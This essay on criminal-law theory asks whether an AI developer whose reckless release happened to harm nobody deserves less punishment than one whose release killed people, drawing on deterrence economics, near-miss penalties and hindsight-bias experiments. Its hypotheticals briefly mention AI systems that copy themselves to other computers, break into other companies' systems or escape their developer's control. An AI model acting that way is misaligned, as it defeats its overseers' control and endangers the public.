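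A critic can agree with all of this and still ask why A's sentence should be longer. Zipursky answers cautiously that being more blameworthy makes a person *liable* to more punishment, but a court need not impose it, just as a bank need not lend to everyone who is creditworthy. He then gives some reasons for courts to impose it. A sentence expresses how much the state values the victim, which is one reason it is so troubling that American courts have historically punished people who killed white victims more severely than people who killed Black victims. The state also forbids victims to retaliate, so it owes them some response.

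He gives the example of a drunk driver who speeds down a residential street at 50 miles an hour and hits no one. The punishment might be a $1,000 fine, six points on his licence and a misdemeanor conviction. If the driver had killed an elderly couple, the same punishment would seem to treat their lives as having little value.

That is a convincing reason not to punish the fatal driver lightly, but a weaker reason to punish the other driver much less, because a state could also show that it values pedestrians by punishing both severely. Zipursky warns that accepting the argument about luck may lead people to raise the punishment for incomplete crimes. But someone who thinks the usual fine is far too low for driving like that might welcome a higher one.

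### Is a risk that passes a harm?

All of these defences assume that C harmed nobody. The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argued in 2003 that exposing someone to a risk is itself a harm, separate from any injury that follows. On her view, people have an interest in being safe, and endangering them sets back that interest even if they are never injured. People do seem to care about safety in this way. They pay more for safer cars, and most would rather not live next to a badly run chemical plant, even if it never leaked. If Finkelstein is right, C harmed everyone its system might have killed, and the harm was complete as soon as C released the system.

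It is hard to say how they are worse off. Suppose you drive over a bridge that has a 1 in 100 chance of collapsing, and you never find out. You arrive on time, and the rest of your life goes as it would have if the bridge had been sound. If you had known about the danger, you might have been frightened or taken a longer route, and either would have made you worse off. But a false alarm can also cause fear and detours, so they do not show that the risk itself was a harm. Paying for the safer car does not show this either, since people do it to avoid being injured.

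Treating risk as a harm in itself could also count the same thing twice. If the bridge had collapsed and killed you, it would be odd for your family to complain that you had suffered two harms, a 1 in 100 chance of death and then death.

A better argument for punishing C may be that it wronged people without harming them. Someone who naps in your bed without permission leaves you no worse off, but they have treated your house as theirs to use. Similarly, C treated other people's lives as its own to risk. This argument doesn't require showing that the risk left a lasting injury.

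Finkelstein's argument would in any case do more to justify punishing C than to justify punishing A and C equally. A exposed people to the same risk as C and also killed them, so someone who counts risk as a harm can still think that A did more harm and deserves a longer sentence.

To make sentences equal whether or not harm occurs, a legislature would have to base punishment on risk instead of harm. The philosopher Richard Parker proposed something like this, in which actual harm would count only as evidence of how dangerous the conduct was. New Zealand's Crimes Bill of 1989, which Abdul Aziz quotes, would have replaced much of the law of homicide with crimes of endangering. Someone who acted with reckless disregard for others, knowing that serious injury was likely, could have received a sentence of up to 14 years whether or not anyone died.

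C thought injuries were unlikely, so it would probably have faced a lesser charge of recklessly endangering people's safety, with a maximum sentence of five years. A would presumably have faced the same charge. The bill lapsed in 1993 without becoming law. Abdul Aziz objects to Parker's approach because it ignores whether an offender has invaded anyone's rights. She is writing about people who intend harm, but the objection would apply equally to A.

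### Is C's crime incomplete?

Treating C's conduct as an incomplete wrong suggests that C should get some fraction of the sentence for manslaughter. If it is a complete wrong, the sentence should presumably depend on how serious it is to put so many people in danger, and the legislature need not start from the sentence for manslaughter and reduce it.

Duff's distinction between attacks and endangerment favours the second approach. C wanted a profitable release in which nobody died, and it got one. If either developer failed, it was A, so giving C a "discount for failure" makes little sense.

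The law already treats other crimes this way. A robbery is roughly a theft with violence, but people don't describe the sentence for theft as a discount on the sentence for robbery. Theft is a crime in its own right, and its seriousness depends on what the thief took. Endangerment could be treated the same way, with its seriousness depending on how many people were at risk, how likely they were to die and how good the reasons for the risk were.

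Defenders could then support a long sentence for C, as long as they held that A deserves more. The harm C risked would still make the conduct serious, just as a court can consider a bomb's power in a possession case even if nobody set the bomb off.

This approach also makes B's position easier to describe. A defender would punish B slightly more than C, because of the damaged files, and both less than A.

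### Which defenders would punish B and C?

Defenders of the discount generally still support punishing some conduct that causes no harm. Lippke, for instance, accepts that the criminal law should punish acts that unreasonably risk harm. But he thinks the duty to make an offender suffer in proportion to the harm applies only once there is harm. He would punish failed attempts mainly to deter or incapacitate people. On this view, a court would need a practical reason for each year it imposed on C, whereas A would deserve a substantial sentence even if that sentence deterred nobody.

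| Defender | Why A deserves more than C | What this implies for C |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | A caused the harm as well as being culpable | Punishment, but less than A |
| Duff | Causing the deaths is a different wrong | Punishment for endangerment as a wrong of its own |
| Katz | The successful offender is more wicked | Probably less than A, though his cases all involve intent |
| Ripstein | A completed crime is the basic case | Punishment if the law forbids the release itself |
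| Zipursky | The deaths were something A did | Punishment, possibly far less than A |
| Lippke | Desert depends mainly on harm | Punishment mainly to prevent future crimes |

Dillof sees a problem for anyone who measures desert by harm. If a murderer deserves a heavy sentence because of the death, it is unclear by what principle we could decide how much punishment someone who caused no death deserves. Moore can answer that culpability deserves some punishment by itself, but he must then say how much. Lippke can give up on desert and appeal to deterrence, which makes C's sentence depend on how well punishment deters.

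Dillof's own solution is to let harm affect whether a court *should* impose a punishment or merely *may* impose it, but not how large the punishment is. In the example, a judge should give A the full sentence and may give C the same one. That might suit prosecutors dealing with a new technology, since they could pursue the worst cases and leave others alone. But it would also give them a great deal of power over companies whose conduct was identical.

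Gideon Yaffe's view of attempts is similarly permissive. According to Brink's *First Acts, Last Acts, and Abandonment* (2013), Yaffe thinks that the sentence for a completed crime sets an upper limit for the attempt, and that punishing the attempt less is not unfair. A legislature could accept both claims and still set the same sentence for each.

Some scholars would go further and not punish certain harmless offenders at all. Kadish cites Lawrence Crocker's 1992 article on decriminalizing harmless attempts as support for the old doctrine of impossibility, under which Moriarty would go unpunished.

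Someone who thinks Moriarty should go free because nobody was in danger may have to say the same about C, if its system was never going to hurt anybody. B would have a harder time making this argument, because its system has already proved capable of damaging other people's property.

The strength of C's argument depends on what "never going to" means. A revolver with one bullet is never going to fire if the bullet is in another chamber, but most people would still say pulling the trigger was dangerous. The users' instructions played the same role in C's case as the empty chamber. C's case would resemble Moriarty's more closely if the system had turned out to be *incapable* of killing anyone, whatever its users asked it to do.

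### When the harm avoided is a million deaths

Philosophers who defend the discount usually discuss one gunman and one victim. Suppose instead that C's system would have killed a million people if things had gone wrong. Should C still get a discount, and what punishment would it reduce?

Take ten years for each reckless killing, which is the Model Penal Code's maximum for manslaughter, and assume that an executive has 40 years left to live. Here are three ways to set the sentence for C's executive:

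| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Take 90% off the total for a million deaths | 10% of 10 million years | 1 million years, or life in practice |
| Take 90% off what A's executive could actually serve | 10% of 40 years | 4 years |
| Punish the expected number of deaths | 1% of a million deaths, at 10 years each | 100,000 years, or life in practice |

The discount makes no practical difference under the first method, because it would have to exceed 99.9996 percent before C's executive could expect to leave prison. The punishment under this method also doesn't depend on probability, so someone who ran a 1 in a billion risk of a million deaths would get life too.

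The second method keeps a visible discount, but it makes C's sentence depend on how long people live. C's executive would get four years whether the risk was to a million lives or a billion. If A's executive were 75 and had only ten years left to live, C's executive would get one year.

The third method treats endangerment as a complete wrong and measures it by its own seriousness, so it fits best with the idea that C did not fail at anything. Under this method, a 1 in a million chance of killing a million people counts as one expected death and brings ten years in prison. Some people would find that excessive for such an unlikely harm. Others would reply that if a million companies each took such a risk, a million people would die on average.

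If a lighter sentence expresses relief, then C, which came close to killing a million people, should presumably get a larger discount than a driver who came close to killing one. It would be strange to reward a developer for endangering more people. Duff could answer that C's sentence should start higher because its wrong was much more serious, but he would still need to explain why the relief should not grow as fast as the seriousness.

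Zipursky's reasons apply only to A. Nobody can identify the million people who would have died, so no family will feel that a light sentence for C insults someone they lost. That removes one reason to punish C as severely as A, but a light sentence may still be too lenient.

A defender can therefore support a very severe sentence for C. The main constraint is that A must be punished more severely, and few punishments are more severe than life in prison. If A's executive must serve longer than C's, the legislature has to keep the maximum sentence for endangerment below life, perhaps at 20 years, however many people were at risk. If convicting A of killing people and C of endangering them is enough of a difference, both executives could spend the rest of their lives in prison.

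## Deterrence when the worst outcome leaves no one to punish

Arguments about desert don't settle how long C's sentence should be. Critics of the discount need another reason to choose between levelling up and levelling down, and a defender like Lippke would punish C mainly to prevent future crimes. So both need to know how well the threat of punishment would deter developers from taking the risk.

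The Model Penal Code's argument for leniency toward failed murderers doesn't apply to reckless people. Kadish points out that reckless people expect no harm, so they discount a penalty that applies only if harm occurs. In his view, the law deters fully only if it threatens punishment whether or not anyone gets hurt.

How much deterrence does the law lose if it can't try A? Take the Code's maximums of ten years for manslaughter and one year for reckless endangerment, and treat A's deaths as a single count. An executive who takes a 1 in 100 risk faces these average sentences:

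| Harmless releases that courts punish | If A can be tried | If A can't be tried | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.09 years | 0.99 years | 9% |
| One in ten | 0.20 years | 0.10 years | 50% |
| None | 0.10 years | None | 100% |

Courts may never try A. That hardly matters for deterrence if they reliably punish developers like C, but if they punish nobody until people die, the threat of punishment depends entirely on that trial.

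Kadish describes a similar problem with intentional crimes. When a bribe or a drug sale succeeds, usually nobody reports it, and the offender is more likely to be caught if the other party is a police officer. Lighter sentences for failed attempts then reduce the only penalty that many offenders realistically face. Treason is the extreme case, because the leaders of a successful coup control the courts afterwards, so a state that wants to deter coups has to punish the ones that fail.

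A catastrophe could also put A beyond the reach of the courts, although A, unlike the plotters, doesn't want one to happen. In the worst cases, A's executives would die along with everyone else. If a 1 in 100 chance of dying did not stop them from releasing the system, the same chance of a trial probably wouldn't have either.

### Why not raise the penalty for harm?

An economist might reply that a high penalty can offset a low probability. Suppose skipping a safety check saves a factory $1,000 and creates a 1 in 100 chance of an accident. A fine of $50,000 after an accident costs the factory $500 on average, so it skips the check. A fine of $150,000 costs it $1,500 on average, so it does the check, and the state never has to fine factories that had no accident.

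*Deterrence and the Punishment of Attempts* (Shavell, 1990) explains why this isn't always enough. Penalties have an upper limit, since nobody can pay more than they own or serve more than a lifetime in prison. Once the penalty for causing harm reaches that limit, the state can increase deterrence only by making punishment more likely. Punishing attempts does that at little extra expense, because police looking for people who caused harm will also find some who tried and failed.

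Shavell counts any potentially harmful act as an attempt, whether or not the person wanted the harm, so his analysis covers C's release.

Shavell finds that a court with full information could calculate the potential harm and punish the attempt as severely as if the harm had happened. A court with less information should try to find out how likely the attempt was to succeed. A lighter penalty can be right if the failure suggests that the act was less dangerous, as when a poisoner's victim survives because the dose was small. C's good luck is too weak as evidence that the act was less dangerous to justify a much lighter penalty.

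Prison can make a penalty more severe than any fine the offender could pay. *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent* (Shavell 1985) bases the case for prison partly on whether the fine needed to deter someone exceeds what they own. The state should use fines as far as possible first, because prison costs more to impose. This usually makes prison more important for poor offenders than for rich companies. An AI developer may be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but it could cause so much harm that it is in much the same position as a poor offender, because the fine needed to deter it could exceed its assets.

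Potential victims can also help prevent crime. *Economics of the Law of Criminal Attempts* (Ben-Shahar and Harel, 1996) takes what it calls a victim-centered perspective. From that perspective, the discount lets offenders benefit from other people's precautions. If you fit a better lock and a burglar fails to open it, the burglar gets a lighter sentence. Similarly, if a power company's defences stop C's system from shutting down the grid, C gets a lighter punishment. The power company still has good reasons to keep its defences, but C has less reason to build its own.

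### A reason to stop

Cesare Beccaria, the eighteenth-century Italian reformer, favoured lighter punishment for attempts because it gives offenders a reason to stop before they do any harm. Kadish doubts that it makes much difference, because people who have done enough to be guilty of an attempt rarely change their minds, and cutting the sentence from six years to three would do little to sway someone having last-minute doubts. If legislators wanted to encourage offenders to stop, they would let off everyone who did, but only a minority of jurisdictions treat abandoning the crime as a complete defence.

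Letting off people who abandon an attempt would also be more effective than the discount for failed attempts. A burglar who turned back at the window would go free, while one whom the police stopped there would get the full sentence for burglary. The law doesn't need a discount to discourage a second try either. If a first attempt at murder brought five years whether or not it succeeded, and killing the victim on a second attempt brought ten, a gunman who missed would still have a reason not to shoot again.

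Beccaria's reasoning identifies a real danger in punishing early steps too heavily. Weiss (2015), in *The Robber Wants To Be Punished*, argues that a harsher penalty for threatening someone can lead to more robberies. A robber who has already said "give me your money" will be punished for the threat even if he walks away, so he may as well take the money. A law that punished training a dangerous AI system as severely as releasing it could likewise lead to more releases, because a company that had already trained one would face little further punishment for putting it on sale.

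Kadish thinks the incentive to stop can't apply to reckless people, because once they have created a risk it is too late to stop. That is true of a Russian roulette player, but not of a developer that runs its system on its own computers and can still switch it off.

The penalty for such a developer should leave it with something to lose. If a court took everything B owned after the first incident, B's owners would have no financial reason to withdraw the system before a second one. A fine that grew each week the system stayed in use would give them a reason, and so would a reduction for withdrawing it promptly. Neither requires lowering the penalty for good luck, since both depend on what B does after the incident.

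### Lewis's penal lottery

In 1989, David Lewis compared the lighter punishment for failed attempts to a lottery in which the victim's death or survival determines how severely the offender is punished. On this account, the discount could be fair because equally guilty people face equal chances of severe punishment.

Lewis did not think a successful killer is guiltier than one who misses. In a passage Kadish quotes, Lewis says that the luck of hitting or missing makes no difference to what people are like or how they act. But under the lottery, the offender's chance of the severe sentence equals the victim's chance of dying. A, B and C each imposed a 1 in 100 chance of mass deaths, and each took a 1 in 100 chance of being punished for them.

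Kadish objects that even a fair draw separates punishment from what an offender deserves. Michael Davis thinks this matters only if the draw makes someone's sentence heavier than they deserve. If it only makes another offender's sentence lighter, the loser may feel envy but has suffered no injustice. Kadish replies that envy might describe how people feel after losing a bet, but it doesn't explain the complaint of a prisoner whose sentence the state chose by spinning a wheel.

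Duff, who also responded to the lottery in a 1990 article, can object to it on other grounds. If a lighter sentence is meant to express relief that the victim is alive, a sentence made lighter because the offender drew a long straw expresses nothing about the crime. On Duff's account, a straw can't replace the victim's survival, even if the odds are identical. Lewis's account works only if the two are interchangeable, because it treats survival only as a chance event that decides which equally guilty people get the lighter sentence.

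When punishment depends on whether a risk causes harm, it works like a lottery, but the heavier sentence can't be imposed if the harm destroys the courts. Suppose a hundred developers each take a 1 in 100 risk of such a catastrophe, and the law provides life in prison for causing it and one year for a release that turns out to be harmless. No court would be left to impose the life sentence, so every developer who is ever sentenced would get one year.

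The lottery is still fair in that everyone has the same chance of the severe sentence, but only because that chance is zero. That undermines the reason for accepting the light sentence. C's one year in prison was supposed to be enough because C had also risked a life sentence, but C never ran that risk.

A legislature could restore the threat by holding a real draw. On the day of each reckless release, an official would draw a number from 1 to 100 at random, and the executive responsible would go to prison for life if it was 1, whatever the system went on to do. If the present discount is a fair lottery, this draw should be fair too. Most people would find it monstrous to imprison C's executive for life because of a number, which suggests that they support the discount for some reason other than thinking it is a lottery.

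The law could also attach the severe penalty to a chance event, like B's incident, that leaves courts able to impose it.

### A company with $200 billion

The effect of penalties for near misses is easiest to see with numbers. A near miss is an incident that did little or no harm but could easily have done far more. Imagine a company that owns $200 billion and is about to release an AI system:

- The system has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion.
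- It also has a 10 percent chance of causing a near miss.
- A precaution that costs $5 billion would halve both chances.

Suppose that the company cares only about its average profit and that a near miss and a catastrophe never both happen. The precaution lowers the chance of a catastrophe by half a percentage point, which saves society $50 billion on average, so it is well worth $5 billion.

Spending the $5 billion isn't worth it to the company if the law penalizes only catastrophes. Even if the courts survived and took everything the company owned, it would lose $200 billion, not $10 trillion. Half a percent of $200 billion is $1 billion, so the company would spend $5 billion to save an expected $1 billion. A higher fine wouldn't change this, because the company has no more money to lose.

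If the company also faces a $100 billion penalty for a near miss, the precaution saves it another $5 billion in expected penalties by lowering the chance of a near miss by five percentage points. The total expected saving is then $6 billion, so the company takes the precaution.

If the catastrophe would also destroy the courts, the company can ignore the $1 billion, because nobody would collect it. The precaution then saves exactly what it costs, so the penalty would have to be slightly more than $100 billion. The table gives the penalty at which the company breaks even on the precaution:

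| What the law penalizes | If courts survive a catastrophe | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Only a catastrophe | $1 trillion, which the company can't pay | No penalty works |
| A near miss | $80 billion | $100 billion |
| Releasing without the precaution, always detected | $4 billion | $5 billion |
| Releasing without the precaution, detected half the time | $8 billion | $10 billion |

(The last three rows assume that a company whose catastrophe leaves the courts standing still loses everything.)

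The penalty falls as the event that triggers it becomes more common, so punishing C need not mean giving C the sentence A deserves. If inspectors always notice a missing precaution, a fine of a little over $5 billion is enough, even though the catastrophe would cost two thousand times as much.

*The Scope of Punishment* compares penalties for dangerous acts with penalties for harm in general terms. In its simple model, where people care only about average outcomes, both deter equally well. Penalties for acts are smaller but fall on more people. When people disagree about how likely the harm is, the better choice depends on whether the enforcer or the average individual knows more.

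An AI developer probably knows more about its own system than a regulator does, which favours waiting for harm before imposing a penalty and letting the developer decide how careful to be. But this works only if the developer can pay for the harm. A near-miss penalty is a compromise between waiting for harm and prescribing precautions in advance. It gives the developer a reason to find out which precautions work, so the regulator doesn't have to know, and it applies while the developer can still pay.

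### What the near-miss penalty leaves out

A penalty of $100 billion is enough to make the company take this precaution, but not to make it pay for the whole risk. Without the precaution, the release creates $100 billion of expected harm. A near miss happens one time in ten, so to recover that amount a court would have to charge $1 trillion for each near miss, five times what the company owns.

The shortfall affects more expensive precautions. Even if a near miss cost the company its entire $200 billion, halving both risks would save it only $11 billion, so it would refuse to spend $20 billion on a precaution that did this and saved society $50 billion.

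The lack of anyone to punish after the worst outcome also affects whether the company releases the system at all. Suppose the release is worth $20 billion to the company and nothing to anyone else. Even with the $5 billion precaution, the system causes $50 billion of expected harm, so society would be better off without it. With a near-miss penalty of $100 billion, the company expects to pay only $6 billion in penalties. After paying for the precaution, it still expects to gain $9 billion, so it goes ahead. A legislature that wanted to prevent the release would have to forbid it or threaten the executives with prison.

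The same arithmetic applies to prison. For an executive with 40 years left to live, a 1 percent chance of life imprisonment after a catastrophe is an expected sentence of about five months. A 10 percent chance of four years after a near miss gives the same expected sentence, and that threat still works if the catastrophe would end the courts. Executives may not treat the two threats as equal. Someone who fears any time in prison would presumably be deterred more by the 10 percent chance.

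A more serious weakness is that a company could prevent near misses without preventing catastrophes. Suppose that for $2 billion it could install a filter that halved the number of minor intrusions but did nothing about the failures that might kill people. With a near-miss penalty of $100 billion, the filter would save the company $5 billion. The real precaution would then save it only another $3.5 billion, which is less than the $5 billion it costs. The company would buy only the filter, and the chance of a catastrophe would stay at 1 percent.

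So a court has to ask whether an incident was a smaller version of the disaster. B's damaged files might show that its system could escape the company's control, or merely that someone had given the system the wrong password. If courts punished both kinds of incident equally, developers would spend money preventing whichever kind was cheaper to prevent.

### Concealment

The main objection to punishing near misses is that companies will hide them. Nobody can hide mass deaths, but a developer may be the only one who knows that its system tried to copy itself to another computer. If reporting the incident costs the company $100 billion, it has a strong incentive to delete the logs. Other developers then won't learn about the fault, and the penalty may make a catastrophe more likely.

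A company's incentive to report a near miss depends on how likely it is to get caught hiding one. Suppose the law takes all $200 billion from a company that gets caught. If the chance of getting caught is 50 percent, hiding costs $100 billion on average, so the company will report as long as the penalty for a reported near miss is lower than that. A penalty of $90 billion would encourage it to report, and would also encourage it to take the precaution if the courts would survive a catastrophe.

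If a company that hides a near miss has only a 30 percent chance of getting caught, hiding costs it $60 billion on average. It will report only if the penalty for a reported near miss is at most $60 billion, but it will take the precaution only if that penalty is at least $80 billion. Fines alone can achieve both only if the authorities would discover at least 40 percent of hidden near misses, or more than half if the catastrophe would destroy the courts.

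Some near misses are much easier to discover than others. When a system breaks into another company's computers, as in the attack on Hugging Face, the victim has its own records and a strong reason to complain. When an incident happens during training or internal use, only the developer and its staff have the evidence.

Aviation has dealt with concealment by waiving some penalties for people who report. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run it since 1976, because people in aviation were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could punish them. NASA removes names before it shares what it has learned.

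A pilot who reports a violation can avoid a fine or the suspension of their licence, although the FAA may still record that the violation happened. The waiver applies only under these conditions:

- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.
- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
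- The FAA has not found the pilot to have committed another violation in the previous five years.

The waiver therefore protects a pilot who reports straying into restricted airspace after misreading a chart, but not one who flew through it on purpose to save fuel. It weakens deterrence only slightly, since it is hard to deter people from mistakes they don't know they are making. Pilots also have an unusually strong reason to be careful, because their own lives are at risk.

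B would not qualify for the waiver on these terms. It knew there was a 1 in 100 chance of mass deaths and released the system anyway, which is closer to deliberately flying through restricted airspace than to misreading a chart. Extending the waiver to B would also defeat the purpose of the near-miss penalty. If reporting a near miss cancelled the whole $100 billion penalty, the company in the example would report every one, pay nothing and go back to skipping the $5 billion precaution.

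The aviation rule might work better for B's employees. An engineer who gave the system too much access by mistake could report it without being prosecuted or fired, while the company would still pay the penalty. This would make near misses harder to hide, because employees would have little to fear from reporting them. If the rule raised the chance of discovery from 30 percent to 50 percent, the $90 billion penalty would start to deter the company. The company could still try to pay employees to stay silent, so the law would probably have to punish executives who did this.

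## How knowing the outcome distorts judgements of risk and blame

A court that tries B or C has to judge how large the risk was while knowing that no disaster followed, whereas a court that tries A knows that one did. Psychologists have found that knowing the outcome changes both how likely people think the harm was and how much punishment they want.

### Wrongness, blame and punishment

Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, tested how far people's judgements depend on what someone believed, what they wanted and what happened. In one of his stories, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. The versions differ in whether she expects the heat to burn her partner's hand, whether she wants it to, and whether it does. A separate group of 160 people answered each question on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how much of the variation in their answers each factor explained:

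| Question | What she believed | What she wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The outcome hardly affected how wrong people thought Jenny's behaviour was. It had a substantial effect on how much they would punish her, but a smaller one than what she believed. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026), a review of research on moral judgement, still cites these experiments for the finding that people judge wrongness mainly by what someone believed and wanted.

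Jenny either expects the burn or doesn't, whereas C thought harm was possible but unlikely. The experiments in *They should have known better* are closer to C's case because they concern a driver who may or may not have been negligent. Most participants punished her heavily only if she had been negligent and the outcome was also bad. If people judge AI companies the same way, few would want to punish C heavily for recklessness alone.

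Suppose Jenny means to burn her partner, who lets go in time but then picks up another piece of hot metal and is burned by that. Cushman also found that people gave Jenny *less* blame and punishment in this case than if her partner had escaped unhurt. He proposes that we judge in two ways at once. We start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, and we also start from an action and consider the person's state of mind. When we trace the harm to something else, we blame Jenny less. C might similarly look more innocent after another company's system caused a disaster, even though C's own release would be the same.

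People also punish by results when real money is at stake. In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009), 180 people played in pairs. In the main version, one player divided $10 by choosing one of three dice and rolling it. The selfish die gave the roller all the money on four of its six faces. The other two dice usually produced an even split or a generous one, but any die could leave the roller with all, half or none of the money. The other player could then add up to $9 to the roller's winnings or take up to $9 away, without paying anything.

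Choosing the selfish die instead of the fair one cost the roller $1.47 on average, while a selfish result cost $4.29. Of the 30 people who responded to a roller's choice of die, 11 considered only the result, none considered only the choice, and 14 considered both. The other five always gave the full reward.

Some of this effect was probably a wish to even out the money, since a selfish result still cost the roller $2.17 when the roller had no choice of die. Cushman and colleagues attribute the rest, about half the effect, to the roller's partial control over the result. Many people apparently hold others responsible for outcomes they only partly controlled, as A did.

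### Comparing both cases side by side

Jurors normally see only one outcome, whereas critics of the discount ask us to compare two people who did the same thing with different results. Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck* (2019), tested whether this comparison changes people's judgements. In their story, Anna leaves her two-year-old son beside a bath while she answers the phone, and returns five minutes later to find that he has drowned. Beth does the same and finds her son where she left him.

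Among people who read only one mother's story, those who read about Anna judged her more harshly than those who read about Beth judged Beth. But when 95 people read both stories, 87 percent blamed the mothers equally, though only 64 percent assigned them equal punishment.

In another story, a toymaker uses paint from a supplier that has previously had problems with lead, and doesn't test it. Either three children die of lead poisoning or the paint turns out to be safe. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (2023), added a farmer who spends her flood-protection budget on new kitchens for her workers, and a man who speeds through an intersection to test his car. The proportions who judged the lucky and unlucky person equally were:

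| Story | Equal blame | Equal punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Bath | 87% | 64% |
| Toymaker | 83% | 55% |
| Flood | More than 60% | 49% |
| Speeding | 86% | 48% |

People who see only one story blame the unlucky person more, and hindsight bias helps explain why. This is the tendency to think an event was more likely beforehand once we know it happened. Kneer and Machery asked 566 people how likely an accident had been when the mother left the room. The average answer was 59 percent among people told that the boy drowned and 47 percent among those told that he didn't. People who thought the accident was more likely also thought the mother was more negligent, and blamed her more for that.

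Kneer and Skoczeń found the same pattern in ten experiments with 2,043 participants. In the flood story, differences in perceived risk and negligence could explain all of the outcome's effect on blame, but only about a third of its effect on punishment. The rest of the effect on punishment seems to come from the flood itself or from something the experiments didn't measure.

They also looked for ways to reduce the effect. When an expert witness told participants that the chance of a flood had been 5 percent, the outcome no longer made a significant difference to how negligent or reckless participants thought the farmer was, and its effect on punishment fell by about half. Describing both possible outcomes before saying which one happened also helped. Asking people to estimate the risk before they knew the outcome helped less, and a court could hardly do that.

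Some of this effect may be reasonable, since a flood can be evidence that flooding was more likely than people had thought. Kneer and Skoczeń reply that when people saw both stories, about 80 percent of them rated the two farmers' risk almost the same. But someone learning sensibly from the flood would do that too, because the farmers' situations were identical and a flood on one farm is evidence about the risk on both.

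### Does common intuition support the discount?

These results weaken Moore's argument, which relies on the stronger guilt and resentment we feel after a harm. Most people who compare the two cases directly say the lucky and unlucky person are equally to blame. If these considered judgements count for more than reactions to a single story, common intuition supports Moore's critics on blame.

Participants were much more divided about punishment, and roughly half still wanted different punishments after comparing the cases. Robinson and Darley's survey respondents also supported a lighter punishment for an offender who failed by chance. In the dice game, people decided in advance how to respond to every combination of die and result, and the result still affected their responses more than the choice of die did. The intuition that remains after comparison therefore seems to be about what a court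 should do to A, not about how bad A is. That fits Zipursky's account better than Moore's or Katz's, because Zipursky's reasons for punishing A more don't depend on A being more at fault.

The figures are also more encouraging for critics than Feinberg or Kadish might have expected, since both thought the public would resist equal punishment. But giving two careless mothers the same score out of seven is easier than letting A's executive leave prison after a year. Rating two cases together may also pressure people to be consistent.

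A defender of punishing conduct more severely when it causes harm can reply that almost every legal system does so, which gives the practice some authority even if the psychology behind it is mixed. A practice can work even when people don't understand why. Cushman and colleagues suggest that punishing bad results may teach people you will deal with again to take more care, and that results are harder to fake than intentions. Hindsight bias also can't fully explain why criminal codes set lower penalties when no harm results, because the people who draft a code set the penalties for manslaughter and endangerment together and can still choose different ones after comparing the two.

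However, legislators also react to individual tragedies, as Parliament did when it repeatedly raised the maximum sentence for fatal dangerous driving. And a practice has authority in the situations where people have tried it, so custom is a much stronger guide for stabbings and car crashes than for AI catastrophes. Punishing careless drivers after crashes may make the survivors drive better, but punishing A after mass deaths would come too late to teach A anything useful.

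### Three meanings of risk

Even jurors with no hindsight bias would need to know which risk to estimate. Suppose a man builds a machine that releases poison gas into a crowded room if a die lands on six. He assumes the die is fair and the risk is therefore 1 in 6. According to the label on the box, which he hasn't bothered to read, it is a trick die that lands on six half the time. But the factory packed the wrong die, and this one lands on six only once in 20 throws. He rolls a three and nobody is hurt.

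How large was the risk? There are three correct answers, and each matters to a different legal question:

| Meaning of risk | Size | What it helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| As he believed it to be | 1 in 6 | Whether he was reckless |
| As the available evidence supported | 1 in 2 | Whether he was negligent |
| As it physically was | 1 in 20 | Whether anyone was in danger |

The throw carried a physical risk even though he rolled a three, just as Russian roulette is dangerous even when the bullet is in another chamber. That risk depends on how often similar throws of the same die would release the gas. The risk of releasing an AI system likewise depends on how often similar releases would kill people, given the different instructions that users might have typed.

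C believed its release had a 1 in 100 chance of killing someone. Suppose its own safety tests supported an estimate of 1 in 20, but in fact only 1 in 10,000 such releases would have killed anyone. C would still have consciously accepted a 1 in 100 risk, and it should have realized that its tests supported a higher estimate. But C would have a much better defence to a charge that required actual danger.

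The toymaker experiment suggests that many people care little about physical risk. In the lucky version, the paint contained no lead, so the toys could not have poisoned anyone. Most participants still blamed the two toymakers equally, and just over half would have punished them equally.

### Proving a risk that did not come about

Each meaning of risk also requires different proof. To show what C believed, a prosecutor would look for internal estimates, emails and minutes of the meeting where the release was approved. C's public statements about risk might help too. To show what the evidence supported, the prosecutor would need the safety-test results and an expert to explain what a competent developer would have concluded from them.

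Physical risk is the hardest to prove, but experts can copy software and run it again, which they can't do with a river or a pier. They could simulate hundreds of releases with different users and count how many went badly wrong. Rare disasters would take many simulations to detect. Even 300 independent runs would have about a 5 percent chance of producing no disaster if the true risk were 1 in 100. The simulations would also have to resemble the real world closely enough to show whether anyone would have stopped the system in time and whether people would have died.

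One harmless release is very weak evidence of safety, though C's lawyer would point out that the real release went fine. If each release had a 1 in 100 chance of causing harm, 20 in a row would still be harmless about 82 percent of the time.

A catastrophe is stronger evidence of how high the risk was. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that an outcome can help to show how likely it was beforehand, and that courts have handled such evidence inconsistently. People also reason from an outcome to someone's state of mind, which Kupfer et al. call "backwards inference". But if A's documents record a sincere estimate of 1 in 100, the deaths can't show that A believed something else, though they might show that A should have known the risk was higher.

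### Before and after a flood

Jurors find it difficult to give an outcome only the weight it deserves as evidence. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, gave 76 Stanford undergraduates a half-hour recording with slides about a drawbridge in Duluth. Debris caught under the bridge in winter could cause a flood. The city could prevent this by paying an operator $100,000 a year to watch the river and raise the bridge. A flood would do $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth hiring if the annual chance of a preventable flood was more than 10 percent.

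Some students heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before the city had decided. Others heard almost the same evidence at a trial, after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. The results were:

- At the hearing, 24 percent would have hired the operator.
- At the trial, 57 percent held the city liable for not hiring one.

Jurors at the trial also gave higher estimates of the risk, although the judge had told them to consider only what the city could have known at the time. The experiment is a better test of bias than the story about the farmer because the jurors were not allowed to learn from the flood.

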